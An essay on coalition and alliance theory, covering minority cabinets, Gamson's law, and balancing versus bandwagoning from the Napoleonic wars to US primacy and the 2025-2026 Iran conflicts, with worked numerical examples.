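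Kaare Strøm argued in 1990 that minority cabinets can result from sensible choices rather than failed bargaining. A party can influence policy from opposition when the government needs its votes, and it can avoid the losses that often follow a period in office. If enough parties prefer to stay out, the cabinet may lack a majority. In Riker's theory, by contrast, a coalition needs a majority to win.

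A large party in the political centre is well placed to govern as a minority. It can pass one bill with votes from the left and another with votes from the right, without giving either side a ministry. *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems* (Crombez, 1994) presents a formal model in which oversized coalitions give way to minimal winning ones, and then to minority governments, as the largest party becomes larger and more central.

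The evidence for these explanations is mixed. Strøm's account fits Svenja Krauss and Maria Thürk's 2021 finding, cited by Improta, that minority governments are not generally less stable than others. If they were only stopgaps, one would expect them to fall sooner. A divided opposition should also help a minority cabinet, because it is harder for the opposition parties to unite against it. Martin and Stevenson found this effect in 2001, but it was much weaker in their larger sample. Requiring a new government to win a vote of approval in parliament should make minority cabinets harder to form, but it made no difference in that sample.

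### Why parties admit partners they do not need

Riker himself attributed oversized coalitions to poor information, and Improta mentions this as one reading of his results. This explanation is less convincing for cabinets than for wars, because how many seats each party holds is public. Party leaders may still be unsure whether all their members will vote with them, or what a possible partner would accept.

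Craig Volden and Clifford Carrubba suggested in 2004 that including partners it doesn't need for a majority can help a coalition keep its bargains across many bills. Suppose there are five equal parties and three can pass a bill. Each party in the coalition has one bill, which is worth 8 to that party and −2 to every other party. If three parties pass all their bills, each gains 8 − 4 = 4. But once party 1's bill has passed, it can avoid losing 2 by voting against party 2's bill, which then fails. Party 2 can foresee this, so it has no reason to support party 1's bill.

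With four parties in the coalition, party 1 cannot defeat party 2's bill by itself, because the other three can still pass it. Each party gains only 8 − 6 = 2 if all four bills pass, but that is better than no bargain. Two parties that already have their bills could still defeat a later bill by defecting together. Spare members here protect the coalition against defection by its own members, rather than against a rival's offers as in Groseclose and Snyder's vote-buying model.

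Sometimes a party that seems unneeded is necessary for another reason. In the example, W and Y have a majority of one in the lower house, but they may need X's votes in a second chamber, or to reach a two-thirds majority if they want to change the constitution. Improta classified cabinets using only lower-house seats, so some of those he counted as oversized may have needed every member. His figures also can't be used to tell a party that secures a bargain from one that the others admitted because they were unsure of their votes.

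### How partners divide the ministries

The size principle assumes that an extra partner takes a share of the prize. Ministries are the easiest part of that prize to measure, and parties divide them with remarkable regularity. Under Gamson's law, named after the sociologist William Gamson, each party's share of the ministries equals its share of the coalition's seats. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the number of seats that party *i* brings to coalition *C*, then

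$$\text{party } i\text{'s share of ministries}=\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\in C}s_j}$$

David Baron and John Ferejohn's well-known 1989 bargaining model predicts instead that the proposer gets a larger share than an equally placed partner. One party, chosen at random, proposes a division and the others vote on it. If they reject it, a proposer is again chosen at random. When three parties are equally placed and delay does not reduce the prize's value, each can expect a third of the prize from a new round. The first proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers one party a third and keeps two thirds.

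Laver and colleagues compared the two predictions for governments in parliaments where only three parties had any bargaining power. The parties' shares of cabinet posts were close to their shares of the coalition's seats, rather than the one third and two thirds that the model predicted. The party that led the negotiations received no more than another party of the same size. An earlier study by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues had reported a bonus for leading the negotiations, but it measured strength by theoretical voting weights, and the bonus disappeared when strength was measured by actual seats.

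Paul Warwick and James Druckman found that seats also predicted the division of ministries better than those voting weights did, even after accounting for some ministries being more important than others. In *Explaining coalitions*, Lenine treats Gamson's law as a regularity that political scientists knew about before they had a mechanism to explain it. They have since tried to supply one with models, including one by Anna Bassi in 2013.

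Martin and Stevenson note that large parties tend to receive slightly fewer ministries than the law predicts, and small parties slightly more. One likely reason is that ministries are indivisible. In a cabinet of 15 ministries, a party with 4% of the coalition's seats is due 0.6 of a ministry. It will probably insist on a whole one, since otherwise it would gain no office by joining.

These findings support the assumption behind the first forecast for the four powers, that partners divide the gains according to strength rather than bargaining power. A party that wanted only ministries would therefore choose the smallest partner that gave it a majority. Parties often choose otherwise, so the size principle's assumption that they care only about ministries is a greater weakness in parliaments than its account of how partners divide them.

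### Losing without a next election

Staying out of government is fairly safe for a party, which keeps its seats, can vote on every bill and may gain at the next election. Strøm's explanation of minority cabinets depends on this. Staying out of a war is more dangerous for a state, because the winner may absorb its neighbours and become strong enough to conquer it too. Since standing aside can lead to a state's destruction, the frequency of minority cabinets is a poor guide to how often states will do it.

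Parties also receive their ministries as soon as the cabinet takes office, and they can bring it down if the others break the agreement, whereas an ally promised territory has to fight before receiving it. No rule defines how much strength an alliance needs, so one that looks oversized afterwards may have seemed barely adequate to the governments that formed it.

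## European coalitions against the strongest land power

For a state that others might conquer, survival matters more than a large share of the spoils. Kenneth Waltz based his version of balance-of-power theory on this point in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government protects states from one another, so each must secure itself before it can safely pursue other goals. In a passage that Schweller quotes, Waltz reasoned that states would join the stronger of two coalitions if they wanted to maximize power. He argued that they prefer the weaker one because their first concern is "to maintain their positions in the system", which a victory for the stronger side would put at risk.

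Waltz wanted to explain why balances of power recur, and he did not claim to predict what any particular state would do. A few states can therefore stay neutral or join the strongest without refuting his theory. One state conquering the rest would be a much more serious problem for it.

### Balancing against threat

Stephen Walt agreed with Waltz that states usually balance, but he thought they balance against threat rather than power. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that the threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power (such as its population, industry and armed forces), its proximity, its offensive capability and how aggressive others believe its intentions are.

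Walt's definition of balancing as allying against the more dangerous side explains some alliances that are puzzling if only strength matters. The coalitions that defeated Germany in the two world wars became much stronger than Germany. The last countries to join them were bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, but by Walt's they could still be balancing, because Germany remained the more dangerous side. Walt also expected balancing to be most common when the threatened state is strong enough to make a difference, when it can find allies and when the outcome of the war is still in doubt.

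The amendment makes the theory harder to test. Walt gave no formula for weighing the four components against one another, and an analyst who sees a state join an alliance may infer that it felt threatened.

Walt's main evidence came from the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where he classified most alliance decisions as balancing. He also found that economic and military aid alone did little to win allies for the superpowers. This suggests that side payments matter less between states than in Riker's games.

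The region may have been unusually favourable to balancing. *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), a review essay on Walt's book, points out that it was a multipolar region in a bipolar world, and that its states preferred a superpower's support to an alliance with one another. A government that feared its neighbour could seek help from Washington or Moscow. The continental powers that faced Napoleon could seek such help only from Britain.

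Schweller objects that Walt considered only threatened states, and the same objection applies to this whole sample. Schweller cites Arnold Wolfers's comparison to a burning house, where almost everyone runs for the exits, whatever they would otherwise prefer. For Schweller, a harder test would be whether a state opposes an aggressor that does not yet threaten it directly.

Individual decisions are also difficult to classify. Egypt moved from the Soviet to the American side in the 1970s. Steven David called this omnibalancing, meaning that leaders align to counter their most dangerous enemies, whether at home or abroad. Schweller thinks Walt can accept this, since leaders who appease a lesser enemy to deal with a greater one are still balancing. But if Walt's theory allows more kinds of threat, fewer alignments could count against it.

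Lebovic (2004), in *Unity in Action*, looked for actors that behaved alike instead of classifying alliances one by one. He applied factor analysis, a statistical technique, to event data from 1948 to 1993, which record friendly and hostile acts between governments. Walt's account emphasises how Arab states balanced against one another, but Lebovic found more agreement than division among Israel's main adversaries into the 1970s. By the end of that decade the pattern was much less orderly. He concluded that Arab nationalism had limited what leaders could do. However, shared hostility to Israel could also be balancing against it, so his result is better evidence against Walt's picture of Arab rivalries than against balancing itself.

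Walt later treated balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types. According to the 1991 review, he wrote that a state should align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other. Such a policy is close to hedging, and it makes a simple count of balancing and bandwagoning less informative.

### Five centuries of leading land powers

In a 2005 study, Jack Levy and William Thompson examined balancing in Europe from 1495 to 1999. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises its finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) found that great powers balanced much less often against the leading sea power, which was more interested in markets than in other great powers' territory.

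The finding supports a narrower claim than "states join the weaker side", because the strongest state does not usually provoke a coalition when several others are similarly powerful. In the four-power example, B, C and D might worry less about A, with its 38 points, than about one another.

Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose gave a theoretical reason why it should matter so much when a state nears dominance. In their model, a state with more than half of all resources can defeat all the others combined. Suppose that A has 45 points, B has 30 and C has 25, and that A and B plan to divide C. C can give A five points, which brings A to exactly 50. B then has to abandon the plan, because any further gain would make A strong enough to defeat B. A cannot carry out the plan alone, because B and C together are as strong as A.

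C can therefore survive by allying with B or by giving A enough to make B afraid to help A. The 1991 review found no historical case in which states had appeased an aggressor by giving it half the power in the system. It noted that even the surrender of all of Western Europe in 1940 would not have given Germany that much. Real states may also doubt that an aggressor would stop at half, especially when nobody can measure accurately where half is.

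The European pattern does not prove that strength causes coalitions to form. A state that already faces several enemies will raise a larger army, so a hostile coalition can also be a cause of its military lead.

Some members of a coalition against the strongest land power may have joined for reasons other than balancing. When the War of the Spanish Succession began in 1701, Austrian troops in Italy attacked the forces of Louis XIV of France and his grandson, the king of Spain. Schweller cites a historian who judged that the Italians had no great love for either side and wanted to be with the winner. They supported Austria after it won at Chiari, so they strengthened the coalition against France by bandwagoning with the side that was winning in Italy.

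### The wars against France, 1792–1815

France under the Revolution and then Napoleon should be an easy case for balance-of-power theory. It was the strongest land power in Europe, it kept expanding, and its opponents had more resources combined. They fought it repeatedly, but the other three continental great powers did not fight it together until 1813.

| Coalition | Continental great powers fighting France | Outcome |
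|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia | Prussia made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia | Russia withdrew, France defeated Austria |
| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia | France won at Ulm and Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | France won at Jena and Friedland |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria | France won at Wagram |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Austria, Prussia, Russia | Napoleon abdicated |

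The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that balancing is a poor description of much of this period. States also hid from the threat, for example by declaring neutrality, or bandwagoned with France. Some tried what he called transcending, or settling the conflict through agreed rules or institutions. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo went further in 1996, arguing that the continental powers failed to balance between 1798 and 1813 and began to balance only after Napoleon's defeat in Russia. They attributed this to a repeated game in which France rewarded states that stayed out of coalitions and threatened those that joined, with each French victory making the next threat more believable.

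Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that the critics had begun their analysis too late. French governments had sought "natural frontiers" before Napoleon took power, and Britain had been organising coalitions against them since 1793. In this longer view, states that seemed to be bandwagoning were recovering from defeat. Whiteneck lists ten departures from British-led coalitions by five countries. Five followed military losses, and three followed an invasion or the threat of one. Of the other two, one followed a dispute over Poland and the other followed the accession of Tsar Paul of Russia, who was hostile to Britain.

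Schweller's criticism of Walt supports Whiteneck's argument. Walt's definition of bandwagoning would include Austria's submission after a French army had occupied Vienna. Schweller calls this capitulation and reserves "bandwagoning" for choices that states make more freely. By his definition, most of the ten departures are poor evidence that states like to join the strongest power.

Military defeat does not explain everything these states did. Prussia left the First Coalition while it was also busy dividing Poland with Russia and Austria, and then stayed neutral for eleven years. After Austerlitz it accepted Hanover, a possession of the British king, as part of a deal with Napoleon. Whiteneck includes Prussia among the powers that declared war on France in 1809, but Prussia stayed out of Austria's war that year.

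Bavaria is an even harder case for Whiteneck, who describes the south German states as collaborating under compulsion after Austria's defeat in 1805. Bavaria had signed an alliance with France that August, before the fighting began. It feared Austria, a neighbor that had long wanted its territory, and France was a useful protector. By Walt's definition this was arguably balancing, even though Bavaria had joined the power that threatened all of Europe. Napoleon also rewarded Bavaria by making it a kingdom and giving it the Tyrol.

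Whiteneck also argues that states had aims other than security. Britain was at the centre of a trading community it had built with continental partners over the previous half-century, and French policy disrupted this trade. Napoleon's Continental System, which closed European ports to British goods, gave his nominal allies a reason to resent him. This would help explain why states returned to the British side when they could. It also makes the wars weaker evidence for balancing, since a state could join a coalition for commercial reasons.

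His third argument concerns British leadership. He describes two games between France and a continental power such as Austria, one for when Britain is actively leading a coalition and one for when it is not. Each side ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Continental power's choice | France offers a reward | France threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Without British leadership: stay out | Power 3, France 3 | Power 2, France 4 |
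| Without British leadership: join the coalition | Power 4, France 1 | Power 1, France 2 |
| With British leadership: stay out | Power 3, France 3 | Power 1, France 4 |
| With British leadership: join the coalition | Power 2, France 1 | Power 4, France 2 |

France does better by threatening in both games, whatever the other continental power does. Without British leadership, the other power's best response to a threat is to stay out, which gives it a payoff of 2 rather than 1. If Britain provides money, ships and troops, joining the coalition becomes that power's best outcome.

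Whiteneck chose these rankings to represent his reading of the history, so the games clarify his argument but do not test it. The later years of the war are a better test. Austria took British subsidies in 1805 and 1809 and lost both times. Britain had an army in Spain and Portugal from 1808, yet Prussia and Austria supplied troops for Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia. They changed sides in 1813, after he had lost most of his army in Russia. British support probably made balancing possible, but it was not enough while France was winning.

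The continental powers often stood aside and sometimes profited from it, as the critics say, but the critics underrate how often those powers went back to war with France after it had beaten them. Before 1813, the coalitions could not use their combined strength against France at the same time. In 1805, for example, France defeated an Austrian army at Ulm and occupied Vienna before the Russians could help.

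### When forces combine badly

Robert Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), modelled the choice a third state faces when one state attacks another. The third state can balance by helping the victim, bandwagon by helping the attacker, or wait. Powell found no general tendency to balance. The best choice depends partly on whether two armies together are stronger or weaker than the sum of their separate strengths.

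A simple calculation, much cruder than Powell's model, shows why this matters. Let the attacker, the victim and the third state have shares *a*, *b* and *c* of total strength, which add up to 1. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and the winners take everything. Two partners then divide their gains according to their own strengths, since that is roughly what each could expect from fighting the other. Let *k* be the factor by which an alliance multiplies its members' combined strength. The third state's expected share is

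$$\text{join the victim: } \frac{kc}{a+k(b+c)} \qquad \text{join the attacker: } \frac{kc}{b+k(a+c)} \qquad \text{wait: } c$$

Waiting is worth *c* because the third state later faces a winner that holds everything else. Suppose the attacker has 50% of total strength, the victim 30% and the third state 20%.

| Value of *k* | Join the victim | Join the attacker | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (allies get in each other's way) | 17.8% | 18.6% | 20% |
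| 1 (strengths simply add up) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 (allies fight better together) | 24% | 22.2% | 20% |

If strengths simply add up, the third state's choice makes no difference to its expected share. Joining the victim gives it a lower chance of winning but a larger share of the gains, and the two effects cancel out. Any losses from fighting then make waiting the best choice. If the allies combine badly, waiting is best even when fighting causes no losses. Balancing is worthwhile only if *k* is far enough above 1 to outweigh the losses from fighting. In the last row, those losses must be less than four percentage points.

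Bandwagoning becomes the best choice if a state loses sufficiently less by it than by balancing. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and the third state borders the attacker, which would invade it first. If the third state loses three points by helping the victim and half a point by helping the attacker, it can expect 21% from balancing, 21.7% from bandwagoning and 20% from waiting. With the same strengths but a safer location, it would balance.

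Waiting is also a better option if the first war exhausts the winner. If the winner loses a quarter of its strength, the third state faces it with 20 points against 60 and has a 25% chance of taking everything, which is better than any chance in the table. A state that waits is betting on a long war, because it loses this advantage if the attacker wins quickly and keeps its strength.

Expected shares don't account for a state's attitude to risk. With *k* at 1.5, a state that joins the victim loses the war 40% of the time, while one that joins the attacker loses only 22% of the time. After a victory, however, the victim's ally has a partner one and a half times as strong as itself, while the attacker's ally has one two and a half times as strong. A state therefore has more reason to bandwagon if it mainly fears immediate defeat, and more reason to balance if it mainly fears the next war.

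### Where one state conquered the rest

Every attempt to conquer Europe in these five centuries eventually failed, which makes balancing look more reliable than it has been elsewhere. Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth led a comparison, published in 2007, of international systems outside modern Europe over more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency towards balance, and one state often came to dominate the others.

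Balancing failed most clearly in ancient China. Several states competed there for more than two centuries, and they saw the danger from Qin and formed alliances against it. Qin broke up these alliances by making separate deals with their members, then conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Rome also defeated its Mediterranean rivals largely one after another.

Kaufman and his colleagues gave several reasons for such failures. Each state would rather let others do the resisting, and may not know which rival will prove most dangerous. A conqueror that can govern and tax its new territory also grows stronger with each victory, which leaves its remaining opponents less time to organise. New powers entering from outside the system could restore a balance that its original members had failed to keep.

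This last point may help explain Europe's record. Britain and Russia lay at its edges, where they were hard for a continental conqueror to reach, and they kept fighting or resumed fighting after France had defeated the states between them. The European cases are strong evidence that balancing can work under such conditions, but not evidence of how often it would work without those conditions.

### When balancing is the better bet

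Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that a continental great power has to weigh the risk of a hegemon, a state able to subjugate all the others, against that of losing territory or influence to its neighbours. Opposing the potential hegemon uses up resources and may lead those neighbours to ally with the hegemon. Joining the potential hegemon protects the state from its neighbours but makes the hegemon's domination of everyone more likely. Much of the theory, by contrast, treats a state as if it faced only one serious danger.

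Frendem argues that balancing is best when bandwagoning would probably lead to a bid for hegemony and balancing would not leave the state vulnerable to its neighbours. Bandwagoning is best when the reverse is true. If both strategies are dangerous, he expects states to mix them. He reports good support for his theory from European cases between 1683 and 1913, though the potential hegemon did not ultimately succeed in any of them.

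Geography helps explain the choices of states that a ranking by strength alone would misclassify. Bavaria, at least at first, had more to fear from neighbouring Austria than from distant France. Britain had no land neighbours among the great powers, so it could oppose France for two decades without the danger that Austria or Prussia faced each time it went to war. Britain also had a strong reason to oppose France, because a power that controlled the continent could spend less on its army and more on a fleet.

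A state should therefore balance when the leading power is close to being able to defeat everyone else, enough allies will fight at the same time to make a difference, and the state is reasonably safe from its other neighbours. If its allies are slow, distant or likely to make a separate peace, an exposed state will often do better to wait or submit for a time, as Prussia and Austria did before 1813. Submission is likely to work only if the state keeps an army and the leading power later suffers a serious defeat, and the state cannot control either.

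## Why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States as the only superpower, and many balance-of-power theorists expected other states to unite against it. John Mearsheimer had forecast in 1990 that Europe would return to the instability of a multipolar system. Waltz thought that NATO would not long survive the loss of its enemy. Christopher Layne argued in 1993 that new great powers would rise to balance the United States, probably by about 2010. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005), Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Layne also allowed for a wait of fifty years, which makes his forecast very hard to test.

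By the end of the 2000s, no coalition had formed against the United States, and twelve formerly communist countries had instead joined NATO. Simms (2011) describes two moments when a coalition seemed possible. In 1999 NATO intervened in Kosovo without the approval of the UN Security Council. This outraged Russia and China and led to talk of an alliance between them, but they reached no formal agreement. In 2003 France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, but this led only to a small meeting that critics mocked as the "chocolate summit". European defence spending also fell after the Cold War.

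### Why a sea power provokes less opposition

Levy and Thompson do not find the absence of a coalition puzzling, because the main claims of balance-of-power theory come from Europe's experience with land powers. Their 2010 study compared alliance patterns over five centuries with the concentration of sea power, meaning how far one state led the others. When sea power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power tended to be fewer and smaller, while alliances on its side tended to be more frequent and larger. If states balanced against power as such, a stronger leader should have faced more and larger coalitions.

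Levy and Thompson base their explanation on what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a frontier, seize territory and replace a government. A sea power usually has a smaller army and builds its navy to protect trade, so it has less ability to conquer another great power and less reason to try. Levy and Thompson accept that governments resent unfair access to markets but argue that governments fear invasion far more. They extend the argument to the United States, which leads in air and space as well as at sea.

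States can also gain from allying with a leading sea power. It is usually the leading economic power too, so it can offer them trade as well as military or diplomatic help against a dangerous neighbour. Some states join it simply to share the spoils of a war they expect it to win.

But the correlation could have another cause. A leading sea power is often strongest just after winning a great war alongside allies, as Britain was in 1815 and the United States in 1945. The war would then account for both its lead and its many alliances. The sample of leading sea powers is also small, mainly the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States since.

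Britain did once face such a coalition. France, Spain and the Netherlands fought it during the American War of Independence, and no great power took its side. But all three had navies, colonies and overseas trade, so the case fits Levy and Thompson's view that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers.

### The size of the lead and the leader's intentions

Brooks and Wohlforth gave a different explanation in their 2008 book *World Out of Balance*. In a passage that Simms quotes, they called balancing "prohibitively costly" for the other major powers. But Simms thought the European Union, China and others together had enough economic power to balance the United States easily.

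Both claims can be true, because a coalition whose members together outweigh the leader may still need almost all of them to keep their promises. Suppose the leader has 40 of 100 points and six other powers have 10 each. Five of the six must fight together to outweigh it. If each has a 70% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the coalition has only a 42% chance of being strong enough. If the leader has 30 points and seven others have 10 each, any four are enough, and that chance rises to 87%.

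The leader's own alliances matter more. If two of the six smaller powers are its allies, the other four can at best equal it, however reliable they are. Much of the economic power Simms had in mind belonged to American allies in Europe. The size of the American lead does not explain why these countries remained allies.

Walt's explanation, as Brooks and Wohlforth summarise it, is partly that the Soviet collapse left the United States so far ahead that a coalition was hard to assemble, and partly that other states believed American intentions were benign. On this account, the Iraq war was undermining that belief. Walt's theory also treats distant states as less threatening, and oceans separate the United States from every other major power except Russia, which is close only across the Bering Strait.

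These explanations lead to different expectations about two later developments.

| Explanation | Expected after the invasion of Iraq | Expected as China grows stronger |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is too large | No new balancing | More balancing against the United States |
| Intentions seem benign and the leader is distant | More balancing against the United States | China's neighbours oppose it if it seems aggressive |
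| The leader is a sea power | Little balancing by great powers | China's neighbours seek American help |

The aftermath of the Iraq War counts against the idea that aggressive conduct alone causes balancing. Walt could answer that European governments disliked the war without feeling threatened by it. In *Waiting for Balancing*, Lieber and Alexander (2005) similarly argued that American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, and that most other countries either shared American aims in the war on terrorism or had no direct stake.

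China's rise gives some support to all three explanations. As the American lead narrowed, China built up its forces, and Layne later suggested that its rise might gradually be fulfilling his forecast. Japan and Australia strengthened their military ties with the United States. A shrinking lead can help explain when a rival starts to compete, but not which side other states choose.

Nuclear weapons probably mattered too. Russia, China and France could deter an invasion whatever the United States intended, so they needed allies less than Austria or Prussia did against Napoleon.

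### The dispute over soft balancing

Some scholars argued that balancing had already begun in a milder form. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were using international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American policy without directly challenging American military power. He warned that this could become hard balancing, through military build-ups and alliances, if the Bush administration continued its aggressive unilateral policies. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, cited opposition to the Kosovo and Iraq wars as examples of soft balancing. He thought hard balancing was absent because no other major power feared for its existence as a sovereign state.

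Lieber and Alexander replied that soft balancing looked just like ordinary diplomatic friction. Such friction was common among allies during the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth recall that in the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the US Treasury to undermine the Bretton Woods monetary system. America's major European allies also declined to help it in Vietnam. These governments were plainly not rivals of the United States in the way the Soviet Union was.

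Brooks and Wohlforth proposed a way to distinguish soft balancing from obstruction with other motives. A government may obstruct the United States to make money, deal with a regional danger, change a policy it thinks mistaken or win votes at home. They count an action as soft balancing only if the government would not have taken it against a less powerful United States. The action must also promise to constrain American power, and the government must be willing to sacrifice other goals for it.

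They applied this test to Russia's partnerships with China and India, which they considered in some respects the strongest case for soft balancing because Russian arms sales did shift military power. But the 2001 treaty between Russia and China had no mutual defence clause, and neither country gave up anything important in its relations with Washington. Russia's arms industry badly needed customers. Only 20% of the country's operational weapons were modern by 2000, and its own forces could not use most of what the factories produced. Russia also tended to sell more advanced weapons to India than to China, which fits wariness of China better than an attempt to build a counterweight to the United States.

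The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional body that includes Russia, China and several Central Asian states, did not qualify as a balancing coalition against the United States either. Its members had agreed mainly on fighting terrorism. Russia and China supported the American campaign in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001, and Brooks and Wohlforth describe this support as bandwagoning.

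The test depends heavily on motive, which is hard to establish when governments keep their deliberations secret. It can also miss important effects. Russia may have sold weapons to China only for money, but the sales still strengthened China's forces.

Erik Voeten argued that the existence of only one superpower can encourage other states to resist it, even if none of them is trying to reduce its power. In the early 1980s, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl supported the deployment of American missiles although most Germans wanted to postpone it. In 2002 his successor Gerhard Schröder opposed the coming Iraq war with an election approaching. Schröder, unlike Kohl, did not have to consider how a quarrel with Washington would affect a contest with the Soviet Union. Voeten's argument explains the friction that Pape and Paul observed without treating it as an early stage of hard balancing.

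American allies did not balance in the way Pape feared. His warning was conditional, though, and the next administration was less willing to wage preventive war, so events in the 2000s never fully tested it.

### Rivals and allies in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term has been a harder test of the idea that other states see the United States as benign. Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, describes a strategy of extracting concessions, tribute and displays of deference from both allies and adversaries. Foreign Affairs' *America the Predatory Hegemon* (2026), a summary of his argument, mentions tariffs, military intervention and threats of territorial conquest. Levy and Thompson expect little opposition to a leading sea power partly because it is supposed to leave other leading powers' territory alone, and threats of conquest weaken that reason. Trump has repeatedly said that the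 United States should acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

Walt expects this strategy to work for a time and then fail, because other great powers, especially China, give states ways to depend less on the United States. So far, American allies have mostly hedged. Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines have strengthened their ties with Washington while also developing other options. European governments are rearming, but mainly against Russia and partly because the United States has demanded it. This fits Mearsheimer's view in 2001 that American allies were acting more independently because they feared the United States would prove unreliable, rather than because they feared its strength.

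China, Russia, Iran and North Korea come closer to balancing. *CRINK Security Ties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined their arms transfers, joint exercises and defence pacts. It found that security cooperation had intensified since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, with notable limits. The other three have helped Russia sustain the war, and North Korea has sent troops.

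Iran received much less help when it was attacked. Hird (2025), in *The Israel-Iran War Rebalances the Adversary Entente*, observed that none of the other three came to its aid during the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. She described the four countries as opportunistic partners with some common objectives rather than a hardened alliance.

The larger war with Iran in 2026 produced mixed evidence of a coalition against the United States. The United States Studies Centre's *Iran isn't isolated* reported that China, Russia and North Korea had not sent troops, but that Russia had given Iran real-time targeting data. China was buying around 90% of Iran's oil exports. *Iran war is pushing the CRINK alliance closer together* (Aris 2026) described the conflict as slowly becoming a proxy war between the United States and China, Russia and North Korea. As of July, the Center for a New American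 Security (CNAS 2026) still judged that each country's own priorities and its wish to avoid direct conflict with the United States limited their cooperation.

Some of this behaviour meets the definition of balancing. China's military build-up is internal balancing, at least in part. Russia gave Iran targeting data that helped it fight the United States, and in doing so risked some retaliation. This is better evidence of balancing than China's oil purchases, which China had commercial reasons to make. Russia and North Korea are allies under a mutual defence treaty they signed in 2024, but the troops North Korea sent were fighting Ukraine, not the United States.

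Alexander Korolev had already classified Russian policy under Vladimir Putin as hard balancing. He identified six conditions that together rule out balancing and argued that only one still held. If the other five no longer hold, balancing is possible, but this does not show that any particular policy is balancing. To show that Russia's was, Korolev used three cases from Putin's foreign policy.

The four countries as a group do not meet the definition of an alliance, because they have made no common promise of support. Russia and China may even have gained from leaving Iran to fight. Bayoumi (2026) argued in *The Iran war is enriching Russia and China* that the war was increasingly benefiting both. If Russia and China held back because Iran was already bearing the burden of opposing the United States, they were passing the buck.

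### When the leader is also a supplier

A state that balances against its main supplier risks losing what it buys. Suppose that *b* is the value of access to the leader's markets, technology and protection, compared with the next best source, and *t* is what the leader demands in return. Arming and finding allies costs *c*, and a successful attack by the leader would cost *L*. If balancing reduces the chance of such an attack from *p* to *q* but ends access to the leader's supplies, it is worthwhile when

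$$(p-q)L > b-t+c$$

With *b* = 5, *t* = 1, *c* = 3 and *L* = 100, balancing is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than seven percentage points. If the leader raises its demands, *t*, to 4, the threshold falls to four points. A state that fears no attack has no reason to balance. If the demands exceed *b*, it can turn to another supplier.

Hedging lowers *b*, because a state that has developed other suppliers loses less by leaving. It therefore makes later balancing easier, even if the state hedges only to protect itself against higher prices or sudden demands. A leader that keeps raising its demands gives its customers more reason to hedge, and they may then be readier to oppose it if they later fear an attack.

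The same reasoning applies to a country that leads in a new technology, such as AI. States that see the leader mainly as a supplier have good reason to keep buying while they look for alternatives. They would have much more reason to balance against it if they thought the technology could disable their nuclear forces or bring down their governments from a distance. The leader's lack of interest in territory and the oceans separating it from them would then offer little reassurance.

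## Joining the aggressor for gain: Europe, 1936 to 1941

A state with little to fear from a rising power may help it attack others to get a share of the gains. Walt recognised this motive and cited Mussolini's declaration of war on France as an example. Schweller objected that Walt's theory still leaves out such states and the aggressors they join. In Schweller's view, states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get something they want. He therefore considered aggression, rather than bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing.

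### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller classifies states by how much they would sacrifice to gain what they covet (*x*) and how much they would sacrifice to defend what they have (*y*). A state's interest in changing the existing order is *x* − *y*, which is negative for a satisfied state and positive for a revisionist power. Schweller gave no numbers, so the values below are illustrations on a scale from 0 to 10.

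| Type | *x* | *y* | *x* − *y* | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances or passes the buck |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, keeps its distance or follows the trend |
| Jackal | 9 | 7 | +2 | Joins a stronger power for spoils |
| Wolf | 10 | 2 | +8 | Attacks, even at the risk of ruin |

Lions are mostly great powers that benefit from the existing order. Lambs are weak or internally divided states that will sacrifice little for any goal. Jackals want more than they have, but they avoid risk because they also have possessions they don't want to lose. Wolves have unlimited aims and do not bandwagon, because other states join them.

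An analyst cannot identify a state's type from its score alone. A state with *x* = 3 and *y* = 1 has the same score as the jackal in the table, but it would sacrifice far less for new territory. The analyst needs both *x* and *y* but can observe neither directly. If the analyst infers them from a state's alliances, using them to explain those alliances is circular.

Schweller also distinguishes several forms of bandwagoning:

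- In jackal bandwagoning, a state joins a rising revisionist power for a share of the spoils.
- In piling on, it joins the winning side once the outcome of a war is clear.
- In wave-of-the-future bandwagoning, it joins a side that seems to represent the coming order, as many poorer countries did with communism during the Cold War.
- In the domino effect, a change in one country sets off similar changes in its neighbours.

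Schweller claims that the prospect of gain motivates all of them, but one of his examples does not fit. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945 because the Allies would otherwise have excluded it from the founding conference of the United Nations. He calls this coercion, so piling on must include some states that act to avoid a loss.

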